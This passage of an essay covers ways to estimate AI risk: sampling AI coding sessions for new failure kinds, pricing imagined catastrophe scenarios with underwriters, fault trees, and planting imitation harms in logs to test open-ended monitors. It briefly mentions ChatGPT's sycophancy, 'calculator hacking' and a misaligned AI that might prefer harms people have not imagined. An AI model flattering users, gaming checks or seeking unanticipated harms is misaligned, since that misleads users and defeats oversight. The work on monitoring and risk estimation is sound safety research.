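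They tried this on records of people using AI to write software, in which an AI judge had found failures of 538 kinds. At first, a session had about a 15 percent chance of containing a new kind of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10 percent. Progress was slow because many of the failures were rare.

All these figures depend on how people classify incidents and what they recognize as a failure. If the agency sorted its 200 incidents into broader kinds and only two of those kinds had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be 1 percent instead of 7, even though the incidents were the same. And if no one thinks of emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm, it won't be counted.

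The rule also assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Incidents from when AI only answered questions are weak evidence about agents that can move money. Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of tasks if the developer knows exactly how the mix has changed. They say the problem would be hopeless if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next. New models and new users may bring such changes.

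Rare catastrophes are a separate difficulty, because the rule counts incidents without regard to cost. If one session in ten goes wrong at a cost of $50, and one in 10 million causes $10 billion of damage, the ordinary failures cost an average of $5 per session and the catastrophe costs $1,000. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would have a 99.9 percent chance of not seeing the catastrophe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage if a failure can be both arbitrarily rare and arbitrarily costly.

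### Inventing the catastrophe first

People have to imagine harms that are too rare to sample. In *Cyber attacks?*, Blanchette and Vaast (2026) want organizations to think ahead about unlikely but severe failures instead of patching each one after it happens. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for this called dark speculation. An agency writes a detailed story in which AI contributes to a catastrophe that people might otherwise never have considered. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency publishes the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, then writes another.

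Dark speculation is modeled on the US Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise for insurers. Carpenter describes the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The whole insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. But dark speculation requires estimating a scenario's probability as well as its cost, and for AI the probability is harder to estimate.

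If the underwriters expect an event once in 1,000 years, with losses of $50 billion, its average cost is $50 million a year. Suppose an analyst who relies only on past events has a 20 percent chance of thinking of this one anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate will be $40 million a year below the underwriters'. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they treat the underwriters' estimate as the correct one. If that estimate is far too high, an analyst who never thought of the event may be closer to the truth.

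Touzet and colleagues recommend risk modeling, which divides a scenario into causal steps and estimates how likely and how harmful each one is. Some of the engineering techniques they review can also uncover new scenarios. To draw a fault tree, for example, engineers start with the damage, such as a hospital without power, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They need to know only the damage at the start. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI scenarios usually cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and leave out part of the chain that leads to harm.

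They also warn that estimates often neglect connections between steps. If two safeguards fail independently, each 10 percent of the time, they will fail together 1 percent of the time. But if the same stolen password disables both, they may fail together almost 10 percent of the time.

Neither method can show that the list of dangers is complete. Carpenter and colleagues admit that writers may favor dramatic or familiar events, and that terrorists could learn from a published story. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret because a misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that people have not imagined.

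### Stories that seem too likely

Imagined scenarios can also seem more probable than they are. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any flood of that kind would also count as a flood in North America. An agency that published a vivid AI disaster scenario every year could likewise lead legislators to overestimate how probable those scenarios are.

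Carpenter and colleagues reply that this is why they separate the writers from the underwriters. An underwriter can read a frightening story and put its probability close to zero. Carpenter argues that having to price the stories would therefore calm exaggerated fears. But the separation helps only if the underwriters are less anxious than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues concede that if both groups are anxious, a single inflated estimate could push the total risk past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay the technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates can balance the inflated one.

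Underwriters are used to pricing rare events, but they have very little data on losses from AI. Even the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. An agency could check whether its stories were distorting underwriters' judgment by giving one group the full story and another a two-line summary. If the first group put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and the second at 1 in 500, the fuller account would probably explain some of the difference. Estimating the steps separately should also help. A story with five steps may sound convincing, but if each step has an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is about 3 percent.

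Refusing to write scenarios also biases judgment, because people act as if a danger they have never thought of has zero probability.

### A fair trial for open-ended monitoring

Open-ended monitoring would prove its value if it caught a new kind of AI harm before that harm appeared in any threat model. To show this, someone would have to save the published threat models on a fixed date, and people who did not run the monitor would have to search them for the harm. ChatGPT's flattery would not count, because British officials had described sycophancy in 2023. Calculator hacking comes closer, but the audit that could have found it came too late. The failures that OpenAI saw in its long-running model are the best candidates, if the company publishes enough detail for outsiders to compare them with earlier threat models.

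Researchers could also test this without waiting for a new harm. One team would invent 40 kinds of harmful behavior, check that no published threat model mentions them, and plant safe imitations in a company's logs. The company's monitors would have only a general instruction to report anything that might hurt someone. If they found 30 of the 40, it would be hard to maintain that a warning system needs a threat model for each harm. Finding only two would suggest that the objection holds in practice, even if such systems could catch many more dangers in principle. Because people would have imagined all the planted harms, even finding all 40 would be weaker evidence about harms that no person could think of.
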